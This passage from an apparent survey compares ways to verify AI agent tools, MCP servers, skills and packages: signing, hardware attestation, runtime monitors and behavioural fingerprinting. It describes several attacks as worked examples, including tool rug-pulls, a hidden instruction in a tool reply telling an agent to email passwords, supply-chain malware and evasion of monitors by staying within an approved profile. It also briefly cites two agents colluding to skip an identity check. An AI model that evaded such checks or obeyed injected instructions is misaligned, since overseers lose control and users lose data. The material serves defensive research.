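- If the version is newer, the client asks the user again.
- If the version is older, a local policy determines whether to allow it, warn or block it.

In one variant, an outside identity provider issues a token for each version of a tool, which makes it easier to withdraw trust later. Another extension checks a policy before each call, so an approved tool may be allowed to read one folder but not another.

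The scheme would stop a stranger from passing off a copy as a well-known provider's tool, as long as the provider's key stays secret, but it protects less against the provider itself. Bhatt and colleagues give the invented example of "Daily Wallpaper" 1.0, a tool with permission to use the internet and change the desktop picture. Weeks after approval, the provider changes the code so that the tool also searches the user's Documents folder for financial files and uploads them. The provider keeps the version number at 1.0 to avoid a new request for approval.

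ETDI's rules require a new version whenever a tool's function changes, but the client can't enforce this because it hashes the tool's definition, which the provider can leave unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the definition could also include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it returns. A change to the contract would then lead to a new approval. But the wallpaper tool can accept the same requests and return the same pictures while it steals files, and in any case the provider supplies the hash. Their claim that ETDI "effectively mitigates" such attacks is therefore too strong.

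Two other controls might catch this theft. A tool that reads a local folder probably runs on the user's computer, where a hash of the program would reveal the new code. If the tool has to request files through the application, the application could deny the request because the user never granted that permission. Neither control would help with the hosted weather server, which misuses the location on its own machine.

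Bhatt and colleagues published prototype code but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how many approval requests users receive. If providers reword tool definitions as often as Kraishan found them rewording their registry entries, users will receive many requests for harmless changes and may learn to accept them without reading. Bhatt and colleagues list the design of these requests among the unsolved problems, along with key management, added delay and the need for providers and applications to adopt the scheme together.

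### Attested Tool-Server Admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) starts from the server instead of the tool. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes software for running AI agents and wanted its agent to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. An ordinary MCP application offers the agent every tool a server lists, which might include one that deletes all the user's messages. Metere's system first decides whether the application may use the server, and then which of the server's tools the agent may call.

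A participating server publishes a short signed document at a fixed web address. The document gives the server's identity, its publisher and its clearance level, which is the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The levels are ranked, for example from public through internal to confidential. The application holds a list of trusted signers, with each signer's public key and the levels they may vouch for. The stricter edition of the software locks this list at start-up so that nobody can add a signer while the agent is running.

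Before the agent uses the server, the application makes eight checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. The document has the correct form and declares that it belongs to an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is on the list of trusted signers.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The signer has authority to vouch for the level claimed.
6. The signature matches the contents of the document.
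7. The level is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document names permitted web hosts, the server is on one of them.

The fifth check prevents a server from being assigned a higher level than its signer may vouch for. If the weather supplier's signer may vouch only for "internal", a document that lists the server as "confidential" fails even though its signature is genuine. The strict edition refuses a server that fails any check, while the open edition issues a warning and the application can still proceed.

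Once a server is admitted, the agent can call only the tools that the operator has listed for that server. The application refuses any other call before it reaches the network. If a malicious email leads the agent to call the deletion tool, the call fails unless the operator listed that tool, even if the server advertises it. The application repeats the clearance check at each call and records its decisions in a log. Each log entry depends on the one before, so deleting an entry later is detectable.

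#### What the tests cover

The software passed all 48 of Metere's automated tests. In these tests, it refused 31 disguised tool names, such as permitted names with extra commands or look-alike letters, and 12 invalid documents. He then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks in bulk, and the software refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged documents.

The large number of tests adds less evidence than it appears to. The software accepts a tool name only if it matches the list exactly, and the model did not have a trusted signer's private key, so by Metere's own account a more capable model would have done no better. These tests are evidence that the code performs its comparisons correctly. The smaller set of tests was more useful because it exposed a weakness in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document copied to a different web host. Metere added the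 eighth check in response.

In one test with Google's live Gmail server, Enclawed forwarded a permitted call and blocked a forbidden one. Google does not publish a clearance document, so for its servers Enclawed skips the eight checks and relies on a connector that carries its own trusted signature. The deployment that prompted the work therefore demonstrates the list of tools but not the signed document from the server. Metere says public MCP servers do not publish such documents yet because no standard exists, and he wants MCP's maintainers to adopt one.

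He acknowledges that the system does not stop an admitted server from misusing a permitted tool and does not inspect the data that passes through the connection. If the weather server starts sending locations to an advertiser, it will still pass all eight checks. The clearance level applies to the whole server, so a harmless search tool and a risky sending tool have the same one. The signer's key can have an expiry date, but the document has none of its own, and there is no online way to revoke a stolen key.

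#### The identity behind a baseline

Metere leaves later changes to a drift monitor, a separate program that watches an admitted server for departures from its baseline. The admission system gives the monitor the server's verified identity and the name of the key that signed for it. When the monitor first observes a tool after admission, it stores a baseline for that server identity and tool name, and it compares later definitions and calls with this baseline. Without a verified identity, an impostor could supply the baseline, and the monitor would treat the impostor's behaviour as normal.

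The eighth check matters here, but the list of hosts is optional. A document without this list is valid at any address, so Metere relies on the security of the connection to exclude a server that presents a copy of the document. An operator who ties baselines to these identities would benefit from requiring the list.

The identity also refers to an operator and a service, not to a particular program. If the weather supplier replaces the code behind its forecast tool, the server's identity, the signing key and the tool's name stay the same. The monitor will look up the right baseline, but it can detect the new code only if the change affects something it observes.

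## Hardware proof of what is running

A customer of a hosted component normally cannot find out which program answers its requests. If the supplier runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor can sign a record of the software it loaded, and the customer can check that record remotely. The weather supplier could then not swap its server program on Friday without changing the record that customers can check.

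### Measuring, signing and comparing

A TEE protects code and data even from the computer's own operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are among the main versions. Both protect a whole virtual machine.

As the virtual machine starts, the hardware and firmware hash the software it loads and combine the hashes into a measurement. In a common method, each new piece of software xᵢ updates a register r:

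rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(xᵢ)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Software can update the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every piece and on the order of loading.

To check the machine, the customer sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The processor returns a report containing the nonce, the measurement and the firmware version, signed with a key that is supposed to never leave the chip. Certificates link this key to the manufacturer. The customer verifies the signature and compares the measurement with an expected value. It also checks that the report contains the nonce it sent, because otherwise the supplier could reuse an old report.

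The customer needs an expected value to compare the measurement with. If the supplier publishes its code, anyone can rebuild the software and calculate that value. If the code is secret, the customer can still store a measurement with the behavioural baseline and compare later measurements with it. A different value would be a good reason to repeat the probes, while a match would show only that the machine had started with the same software.

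### One request to a model on a confidential GPU

Suppose a company wants to send private prompts to a language model that a supplier hosts on an NVIDIA GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. Both the main processor (CPU) and the GPU then need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the hardware, and Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, explain how to tie its reports to the network connection. A request could proceed as follows:

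1. The supplier's machine starts a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the GPU starts in confidential mode. The hardware encrypts the data that passes between them.
2. Inside the virtual machine, the server creates a key pair for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.
3. The company's software connects and sends a nonce.
4. The CPU signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the server's TLS public key. The GPU signs its own report on its firmware and confidential mode, using a nonce derived from the same values.
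5. The company's software checks both reports. It also confirms that the TLS key in the CPU's report is the key in use on this connection.
6. If every check passes, the company sends its prompt. The model processes it on the GPU, and the answer returns over the same connection.

The check on the TLS key prevents a relay attack, in which a dishonest supplier obtains a genuine report from a protected machine while an ordinary computer answers the customer. Many services place a load balancer in front of their servers. If it decrypts the traffic, the check becomes difficult because the customer sees the load balancer's key instead of the protected machine's. Spina and colleagues expect this to affect most real deployments. A supplier can avoid the problem by using a load balancer that forwards connections without decrypting them, or by setting up another encrypted channel inside the TLS connection.

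Slowdown is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted link between CPU and GPU adds under 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The protection covers only the attested machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, places external tools outside the trusted boundary. If the protected model calls the weather server, the reports on the model's machine cannot be used to check the weather server's program.

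### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

A start-up measurement also stays the same if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine an hour later and runs new code. The framework by Spina and colleagues therefore keeps repeating some checks while the program runs. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, wrote it with the companies Invary and Fr0ntierX and published draft 0.9.6 for public review in May 2026. The draft specifies what to check but reports no tests, and an open-source implementation is still only planned.

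The framework divides the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with acceptable firmware? | Signed CPU and GPU reports, firmware versions, proof that debugging is off | Pass or fail |
| Image | Did the machine load the approved software? | Digests and signatures of software packages, a log of programs loaded at start-up | Pass or fail |
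| Runtime | Is the software still intact and behaving as expected? | Changes to the operating system's core, new processes, outgoing connections | Pass, alert or fail |

An appraiser, a program inside or next to the protected area, compares this evidence with the expected values. Only its signed verdict leaves the machine, so the contents of memory stay private. The appraiser repeats the runtime checks every 60 seconds unless an operator chooses another interval. A customer's system can also request an immediate check. If the machine stops reporting for two intervals, it automatically fails attestation.

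A machine fails overall if any active layer or any one of its GPUs fails. If nothing fails but there is at least one alert, the overall verdict is an alert, and the machine keeps its access while the customer's system receives a warning. Otherwise the machine passes. A deployment may leave out the image or runtime layer, but it must disclose this, because a pass based on the platform alone is much weaker evidence.

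Spina and colleagues recommend that a key service give a machine the encryption keys to its data only after it passes attestation, and revoke them if it fails. They advise replacing a machine that fails instead of repairing it, and the replacement has to pass every check before it receives any keys.

#### Model weights

Weight files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider it too slow to hash them at start-up the way the framework hashes programs. Instead, the supplier stores the weights under authenticated encryption, so decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The machine has to decrypt the weights anyway, so it checks them in the same operation and should record the resulting digest as evidence.

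This check shows that the file has not changed since someone with the key encrypted it, but not that they encrypted the right model. So the framework also calls for the model publisher to sign a list covering the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The image layer should also include a hash of the safety settings, such as content filters and standing instructions to the model.

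#### Misconduct within the profile

The runtime layer could catch the weather server's leak, which a customer's probes would miss. If the approved profile allows connections only to a weather data service, a new connection to an advertiser would trigger an alert or a failure. But Spina and colleagues acknowledge that attackers "who operate within the bounds of the behavioral profile" will not trigger a violation. The monitor checks the address but does not read the contents of permitted connections, so the server could hide users' locations in its requests to the weather data service.

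Who writes the profile matters at least as much. Under the framework, the application's operator sets the runtime policy and approves the software. For a hosted weather server, the operator is the supplier. A dishonest supplier could add the advertiser to the list of permitted addresses, and the server would still pass. The operator can't approve an altered operating system, because the platform vendor controls the operating system's reference values. But an ordinary user sees at most a summary of the application's identity and status, without the digests or the list of addresses. To guard against a dishonest supplier, the customer or an independent auditor would need to approve the profile and learn of any change to it.

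The runtime profile also describes programs, not a model's answers, so it could miss a model that begins to give dangerous medical advice without starting a new process or contacting a new address. The draft allows for outside tools that detect drift in a model's outputs, but it does not yet define how they should report their evidence. Tests of a hosted model against a stored baseline could provide such evidence.

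### Putting an agent's tools in the measurement

An agent's behaviour depends on its tools as well as its model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which proposes a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, suggests including the tools in the hardware measurement. This suits agents whose tools stay fixed throughout a session. The TEE would measure the agent's software, model weights and tools together. Before accepting a request from the agent, another system could check one report to confirm that the agent had exactly the approved tools.

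Suppose a company approves an agent with a weather skill and a calendar tool. If someone altered the skill's instructions or added a tool for sending email, the measurement would change and other systems could refuse the agent. An agent that loads new tools during a session would need further checks, and Kurtz and Krawiecka know of no deployed solution for that case. They call their proposal speculative and have not built it.

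Like a signature, the measurement would not show that a tool is safe or suits the task. Kurtz and Krawiecka also point out that harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent with one tool that reads private files and another that sends email could leak the files. The measurement would also cover only the tool's local files. If a skill links to an outside web page, as AIR's test skill did, the measurement would cover the skill but not the page. For a hosted weather server, it would cover the software that contacts the server but not the server's own program.

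Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attestation of the "substrate", meaning the hardware and software under an agent, from attestation of the agent's behaviour. If a program is fixed and always responds in the same way to the same input, proof of the program is close to proof of its behaviour. But an agent chooses its actions as it reasons, so the same approved software can behave in many ways. Ordinary software outside the model also has to enforce the checks, because agents can skip them. In an experiment that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite, two agents agreed to skip half of a mutual identity check that their policy required.

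### Signing a test result

A TEE can also attest to a test result. It hashes the model and the test data, runs a measured test program and signs the result together with the hashes. Anyone can then confirm, without seeing the model's weights, that a particular model obtained a particular score. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation took place, could do this without trusted hardware, but *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes their computational overhead as prohibitive.

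*Laminator* (2024) was an early system of this kind, built on Intel's older SGX technology. For an accuracy test, it produced

Sign(h(M), h(D), a),

where h(M) and h(D) are hashes of the model and the test data, and a is the share of correct answers. It could also attest the make-up of a training set, the training process or a single answer. The extra work added at most 2.05% to the time needed to analyse a data set, 0.32% to training and 0.35% to an accuracy test. For a single answer it added between 39% and 3,955%, because a hardware signature took roughly 30 milliseconds while the smallest model needed less than one. Signing answers with a software key that the hardware had attested once reduced the range to between 17% and 117%.

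Those models were tiny by current standards, with at most 15 million parameters. *PAL\*M* (2026) reports that Laminator does not scale to large language models, and extends the approach to them with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to link a model's test result to its later use. An auditor and a model supplier each send encrypted files to a trusted execution environment (TEE), so neither sees the other's. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks its hash against the one in the log and runs the model only if they match. Each answer comes with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

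Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The TEE slowed the model by about 10% compared with the same number of unprotected processor cores, but the cost per word rose 2.2-fold because the team had to rent a larger machine. Running the model without a GPU added much more to the cost and running time. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as an ordinary GPU and was about 110 times slower. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares an unprotected CPU with the GPU. They estimated that a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times, and more recent figures for such GPUs suggest that it could be lower still.

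Two details limit what a customer can conclude from such an audit. The design allows a supplier to have a compressed copy audited and then deploy the full model, on the assumption that the two behave alike. That assumption needs checking, because in the team's tests the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the full-precision model 58.9%. The audit also publishes only one score, and two versions of a model can reach the same score with different answers. To create a useful behavioural baseline, the auditor would have to write a test program that outputs a more detailed fingerprint, which the TEE could sign just as easily.

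#### Checking an agent's actions against a plan

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) attests an agent's actions instead of a score. The system is for regulators who want to observe an agent before its release. One model reads the user's request and writes a plan of the expected tool calls, in order. Another model carries out the task, and a monitor inside the TEE compares each proposed call with the plan. Suppose a user asks for the forecast for Paris, and the weather server's reply contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. The email is not in the plan, so the monitor blocks it.

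The monitor records every permitted and blocked action in a chain of hashes. For action i, with sequence number sᵢ and content hash mᵢ, the chain value is

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ).

Removing or reordering an action changes the final value. The hardware signs this value once for the whole run, which keeps the overhead low. All the checks added less than 1% to the running time. This figure excludes the overhead of the TEE itself, and apparently also the running time of a language model that judges whether actions comply with privacy law.

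In tests with three different agent models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and no call that followed it, as one would expect from a test for exact equality. It is less clear how well exact matching would work on real tasks, where one call often depends on the result of another, as when an email quotes the forecast. The tests used simulated tools with placeholder replies, and Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless departures from a plan. The privacy judge was less reliable, stopping between 81.8% and 100% of unlawful disclosures and allowing between 90% and 96% of lawful ones, depending on the agent model.

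The monitor also cannot observe what a tool does internally, so KNOX uses operating-system restrictions to block forbidden operations inside the tool. In a set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and the two defences together prevented all of them. The hardware report does not directly confirm that the restrictions were in force for a particular request. Duddu and colleagues propose adding the restrictions to the measurement.

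### What the customer still has to trust

All these schemes depend on the chip maker, which designs the protection and certifies the signing keys. A customer who uses a confidential GPU usually has to trust a second manufacturer as well. The customer also relies on firmware, which can contain flaws, and should therefore reject reports from machines running outdated versions.

Sometimes the customer has to trust an online service as well. Spina and colleagues distinguish evidence that customers can verify directly with the chip maker's certificates from evidence that a cloud provider or the chip maker's service has checked for them. They expect end users to insist on direct verification by default. Such users would have to reject a GPU report that arrives only through NVIDIA's online service. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon is both the cloud provider and the maker of the protection. Schnabl and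 colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several companies so that customers can choose which to believe, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then expose the model.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers secrets from indirect signs, such as timing or patterns of memory use. Firmware updates can close known leaks, but Spina and colleagues list undiscovered leaks as a remaining risk. A leaked prompt harms privacy, but a leaked signing key is worse for attestation because whoever holds it can sign a false report about any software.

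In October 2025, researchers demonstrated this with an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment to observe the memory of a server they could physically access. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says that the attacker also needs control of the operating system and that the attack takes about three minutes. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, in some cases including the secret keys that sign attestation reports, even on fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can also defeat the confidential mode of NVIDIA's GPUs and run AI workloads without any protection. Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

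Intel and AMD replied that their protections did not cover physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also says that TEEs are meant to resist software attacks, and that customers have to assess the machine's physical surroundings separately. Schnabl and colleagues had said their design would resist physical attackers, which now looks too optimistic for the Intel and AMD versions they proposed. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and write that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against such attacks on memory.

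The MITRE framework leaves physical security to the cloud provider. That is reasonable if the weather supplier rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre, where the supplier's staff cannot touch the hardware. But if the supplier being checked owns the server, it has physical access as well as control of the operating system. The customer should then give the hardware report much less weight, or require the supplier to use a data centre run by someone else.

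## Recording and comparing the behaviour of code components

A company that runs a component on its own machine can log the component's behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits any damage, so it does not need a hardware report from the supplier. This method suits code packages, which mostly do the same thing each time they run. Skills are harder to check this way because a skill acts only through the model that reads it.

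### How Preflight records a package

*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for Python packages. Most programs use only a small part of each package they install, so Preflight tests a package as one particular program uses it. Suppose a company's program calls the weather package to fetch forecasts, and the supplier releases a new version. Preflight then works in five steps.

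1. It finds the functions in use. Preflight parses the program, lists the packages it imports and the functions it refers to, and reads the exact version of each package from the project's lockfile. It rejects any package without a pinned version.
2. It generates code to exercise those functions. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, writes a test program of at most 100 lines, called a harness. A conventional program checks that the harness calls every listed function, and the model gets one chance to revise it.
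3. It installs the package and runs the harness in a restricted container, recording system calls and network traffic. It also compares the files before and after the run.
4. It reduces this log to a behavioural fingerprint. Temporary paths and process numbers drop out. What remains is the network endpoints, reads of sensitive environment variables (where programs often keep passwords and keys), lasting file writes, programs started and broad classes of system call.
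5. It exercises the earlier version in the same way and compares the two fingerprints.

The model only writes the harness. It does not receive the logs or control when to stop. In the experiments it produced nine harnesses. Four passed the check on the first attempt and five passed after a revision. The total cost was about three cents.

For a program A and a package P, let F(P, A) be the set of behaviours in the fingerprint. With P_v as the new version and P_b as the baseline, Preflight computes

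Δ_A(P_v, P_b) = F(P_v, A) \ F(P_b, A),

the behaviours of the new version that the baseline lacks. For the weather package the sets might be:

F(P_b, A) = {contact the forecast service, read the weather key}

F(P_v, A) = {contact the forecast service, read the weather key, contact an advertiser, start curl}

Δ_A(P_v, P_b) = {contact an advertiser, start curl}

Curl is a common program for transferring data over the internet. The subtraction removes the package's ordinary network use, so that use raises no alarm. Because the subtraction works in one direction only, Δ does not show behaviours that the new version has lost. Extra personal data sent to the same forecast service could also go undetected, as it could with MITRE's runtime monitor.

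Preflight uses a fixed rule to classify the package from the result. It counts certain new behaviours as critical, such as contacting an unfamiliar endpoint or starting a new program. It labels a package "malicious" if there are two or more critical findings, "suspicious" if there is one and "clean" if there are none, unless a static scan of the code finds something critical. The new weather package would therefore count as malicious. Jandali and colleagues had also planned to have a larger model assess the evidence, but in all five tests the evidence was too long for the model to accept.

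Preflight puts the verdict in a signed certificate together with hashes of the program and its lockfile. A small separate checker lets the program start only if the certificate is valid, recent and clean. If the company edits its program or changes a package version, the hashes no longer match and the program needs a new certificate.

### Five programs, four attacks

Jandali and colleagues tested Preflight on four packages that attackers had compromised. They used LiteLLM in two different programs, which gives five cases.

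| Package and use | Versions compared | Critical findings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM as a client | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | None | Clean |
| LiteLLM as a proxy server | 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 | 2 endpoints, 12 programs | Malicious |
| Ultralytics | 8.3.40 and 8.3.41 | 3 endpoints, 3 paths to curl | Malicious |
| ctx | 0.1.2 and 0.2.2 | 3 endpoints | Malicious |
| DurableTask | No baseline | 3 endpoints | Malicious |

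LiteLLM lets a program call models from many companies. A program can use it as a client, or an organisation can run it as a proxy server that handles everyone's requests. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code to steal passwords and keys and were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains the opposite verdicts. The attacker had put the malicious code in the proxy server's main file, where it runs when a program imports the proxy module. The client program never imported that module.

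The clean verdict was correct for that one program, but the malware was still on the disk, and another program on the same machine could have started the proxy. Version 1.82.8 would have been worse for the client because it added a file that runs whenever Python starts. Preflight might well have caught that, since it logs the whole run, but Jandali and colleagues tested only 1.82.7. They specified the client test in advance but label the proxy test exploratory. The malicious verdict is therefore good evidence that Preflight detects this attack when the affected code runs, but weaker evidence of how it would perform on an attack nobody had yet located.

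The DurableTask verdict is the weakest of the five. Jandali and colleagues had no earlier version they could defend as benign, so Preflight compared the package with an empty set and counted everything it did as new. Two of the three endpoints, Docker's name server and the dummy server that intercepts outgoing connections, belonged to the sandbox. Without them, the rule would have returned "suspicious". Comparison with an earlier version might have removed them, but only if that version had also tried to use the network. The same problem may have inflated the count for ctx, where the paper mentions one new endpoint but counts three.

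The team had also listed the behaviours it expected from each attack. Preflight recorded both of those for Ultralytics, one of two for ctx, one of three for the LiteLLM proxy and neither of the two for DurableTask. A sandbox that blocks the first connection can prevent later stages of an attack, so a verdict can be correct even when the record is incomplete. However, the fingerprint of a malicious version may not reliably show what the attack would do outside the sandbox.

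Preflight flagged none of 100 benign AI and data packages. This is encouraging, but with a sample this small the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. Legitimate updates that add a new host or start a new program would be a harder test, because the rule treats them like an attack.

Jandali and colleagues then tested whether the function-level harnesses were worth using by replacing them, for Ultralytics and ctx, with ones that only imported the package. In both cases, only the function-level harness exposed the attack, because the malicious behaviour did not appear until a program created the package's main object. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. The test also didn't compare the model's harnesses with ones that a simpler program could generate from the same list of functions.

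### Skills depend on the model that reads them

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) divides a skill into scripts and instructions. The scripts are ordinary programs with predictable effects, and a checker can treat them much as Preflight treats a package. The instructions have an effect only when a model acts on them, and the model may act differently each time. When Guo and colleagues ran malicious skills for their benchmark, they had to allow for three outcomes: the agent followed the hidden instruction, recognised and refused it, or carried on as if it were not there.

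A skill's fingerprint therefore also depends on the model, its tools and the task. If a company moves its agent to a newer model, the fingerprint can change even though nobody has edited the skill. A single run is also weak evidence, because the agent in the sandbox chooses which permitted actions to try (*The Devil Wears Markdown*, 2026), and one run can miss behaviour that depends on feedback from a particular environment (*SkillAtlas*, 2026). *SkillJuror* (2026) handles this variation by rebuilding the same workspace for every trial and repeating each task several times.

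With repeated runs, the baseline becomes a distribution instead of a set. *AgentAssay* (2026) reduces each run of an agent to 14 numbers and measures the distance between two groups of runs as

d² = (μ_b − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_b − μ_c),

where μ_b and μ_c are the average fingerprints of the baseline and the new candidate, and Σ describes how the numbers vary from run to run. With a single number, d is the difference in standard deviations. If the weather skill usually makes five tool calls with a standard deviation of one, and a new version averages eight, then d² = 9. If the usual standard deviation were three, d² would be 1 and the change would look like ordinary variation. Averages can hide rare events, though. A skill that leaks the user's location in one run out of fifty hardly moves them, so a checker would still want a Preflight-style list of actions that should never appear.

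#### The agent without the skill as a baseline

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with the skill to the same agent without it, so it does not require an earlier version of the skill. It first reads the skill for behaviour that the advertised task doesn't require, then designs a task that should trigger that behaviour. It runs this task four times, with and without the skill, in an ordinary environment and in one that contains a decoy such as a fake password. It discards anything the agent also does without the skill. It reports a remaining action as a violation only if the action was completed, has an explanation in the skill's files and falls outside the advertised task.

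One real skill, oura-briefing, was described as asking for confirmation before deleting temporary files. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without giving confirmation. The files disappeared only when the skill was on.

On two benchmarks that included clean skills, SkillSentry wrongly flagged an average of 3.24% of them. When the team omitted the run without the skill, this rose to 10%. The reported rates are consistent with only 25 clean skills per benchmark, in which case 10% would be about five false alarms in fifty, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The benefit of reading the files is clearer. When the team removed this step and relied on unguided tasks, SkillSentry found only 8% of harmful skills on one benchmark and 4% on the other, so running a skill reveals little without some idea of what to look for. The full procedure takes roughly one to two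 minutes per skill.

### Four levels of verification

A company also has to decide how much freedom to give a tested skill. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes four levels, which determine when a person has to approve an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Metere argues that if the software asks about every such action, people soon approve all the requests without reading them.

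| Level | Evidence required | Irreversible actions allowed without asking a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | None |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed permissions | Those on the skill's list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | Those on the list, while the software keeps checking its log |
| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its list | As for "tested" |

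The operator sets the level before the agent starts, and nothing can raise it during a session. A skill that has only a valid signature stays "unverified". If anyone edits a tested skill, it loses its level until it passes testing again.

The test for the third level uses a folder of dummy business documents. Several agents take turns for a number of rounds, with instructions that push them to delete, merge or alter files. Let D be the collection of changes made to the files, and S the collection of irreversible actions that the log lists as approved and completed. Each entry in D or S is an operation and its target. The skill passes if D = S in every round. Suppose the log lists only the deletion of a report, but the folder has lost both the report and an invoice. The skill fails because D contains a deletion that S lacks. It also fails if the log lists a deletion that never took place.

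Metere ran 27,000 simulations, with 200 repetitions of five scenarios in each of 27 settings. The comparison passed all 5,400 fault-free runs and failed all 21,600 runs with a planted fault. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each planted fault was a mismatch between D and S, which is what the comparison detects. The simulations varied the numbers of files, agents and rounds, but did not compare good skills with bad ones.

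A larger weakness is that the criterion tests whether the log is accurate, not whether the decisions it records are good. In the simulations the software approved every irreversible request, so an agent could delete file after file and still pass as long as the log recorded each deletion. Metere acknowledges that the test also misses harmful content written to an approved file, and data that an agent reads and sends out through a hidden channel. A weather skill that leaks locations without changing any files could therefore reach the "tested" level. The test seems better suited to checking the software that supervises skills than the skills themselves.

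The "formal" level was only an aspiration in that paper. Metere's follow-up, eight days later, proposes to analyse the scripts in advance and block any tool call outside the skill's list, so the proof does not depend on predicting the model's behaviour. This can limit which permissions the skill uses, but it cannot ensure that the skill uses them well.

### Admitting skills one at a time

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, November 2026) presents an admission scheme with which a registry can test whether a skill improves an agent's work. An agent attempts tasks with and without the skill, and a program marks the answers. The registry generates the tasks only after it has logged the skill's hash, so the skill's author can't prepare for particular ones.

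For task i, let X_i be 1 if the agent succeeds only with the skill, 0 if it succeeds only without it, and ½ if the results are the same. The scheme treats the exam as a series of bets that the skill helps. It starts with a wealth of 1, and after n tasks the wealth is

K_n = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − ½)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Xₙ − ½)),

where λ_i is the size of the bet on task i, chosen before the result is known. With λ = 1, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it alone. If the skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For an error rate of α = 5%, the registry admits the skill once the wealth reaches 20, which would take eight straight wins at λ = 1.

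This guarantee holds no matter how often the registry checks the results, which is not true of an ordinary significance test. In simulations, a registry that repeated such a test after every task admitted between 20.0% and 34.5% of useless skills, instead of the intended 5%.

Authors can also resubmit. A useless skill that its author submitted 20 times passed at least once in 42.4% of simulations, even though each separate exam was valid. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore divide the permitted error among the attempts. Attempt k gets the level

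α_k = α / (2.29 × k^1.6),

where 2.29 is the constant that makes all the shares add up to α. The first attempt has to reach a wealth of about 46 and the second about 139. This cut the 42.4% to 2.4%. It works only if the registry recognises that the submissions belong together, so an author with a fresh account could start again at the first level.

The scheme also limits errors across the whole registry. Each exam gets a level based on the number of earlier exams and admissions, and the stricter of the two levels applies. This is meant to keep useless skills to at most 5% of those admitted, on average. In simulated registries where four skills in five were useless, the proportion of useless skills among those admitted fell from 10.1% to 0.1%, but the registry also admitted fewer of the helpful skills, 82% instead of 95%.

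Such exams need more data than registries usually have. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a typical helpful skill would need 56 tasks if tested alone, or 135 after allowing for the other skills under test. The benchmark behind this estimate has 18 comparisons for each of its 87 skills. On that evidence, the full scheme would admit an average of 2.4 of the 87 skills.

#### Trials with real models

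In live trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the scheme admitted three published skills for writing tasks but none of five skills on mathematics problems from a Google DeepMind generator. One of the five, which contained deliberately wrong shortcuts, lowered Haiku's success rate by 31 points but raised Nemotron's by 5.7, because Nemotron had often run out of space for its answers and the shortcuts kept them brief. Reading the skill's text alone, or testing it with only one model, would not have revealed these opposite effects.

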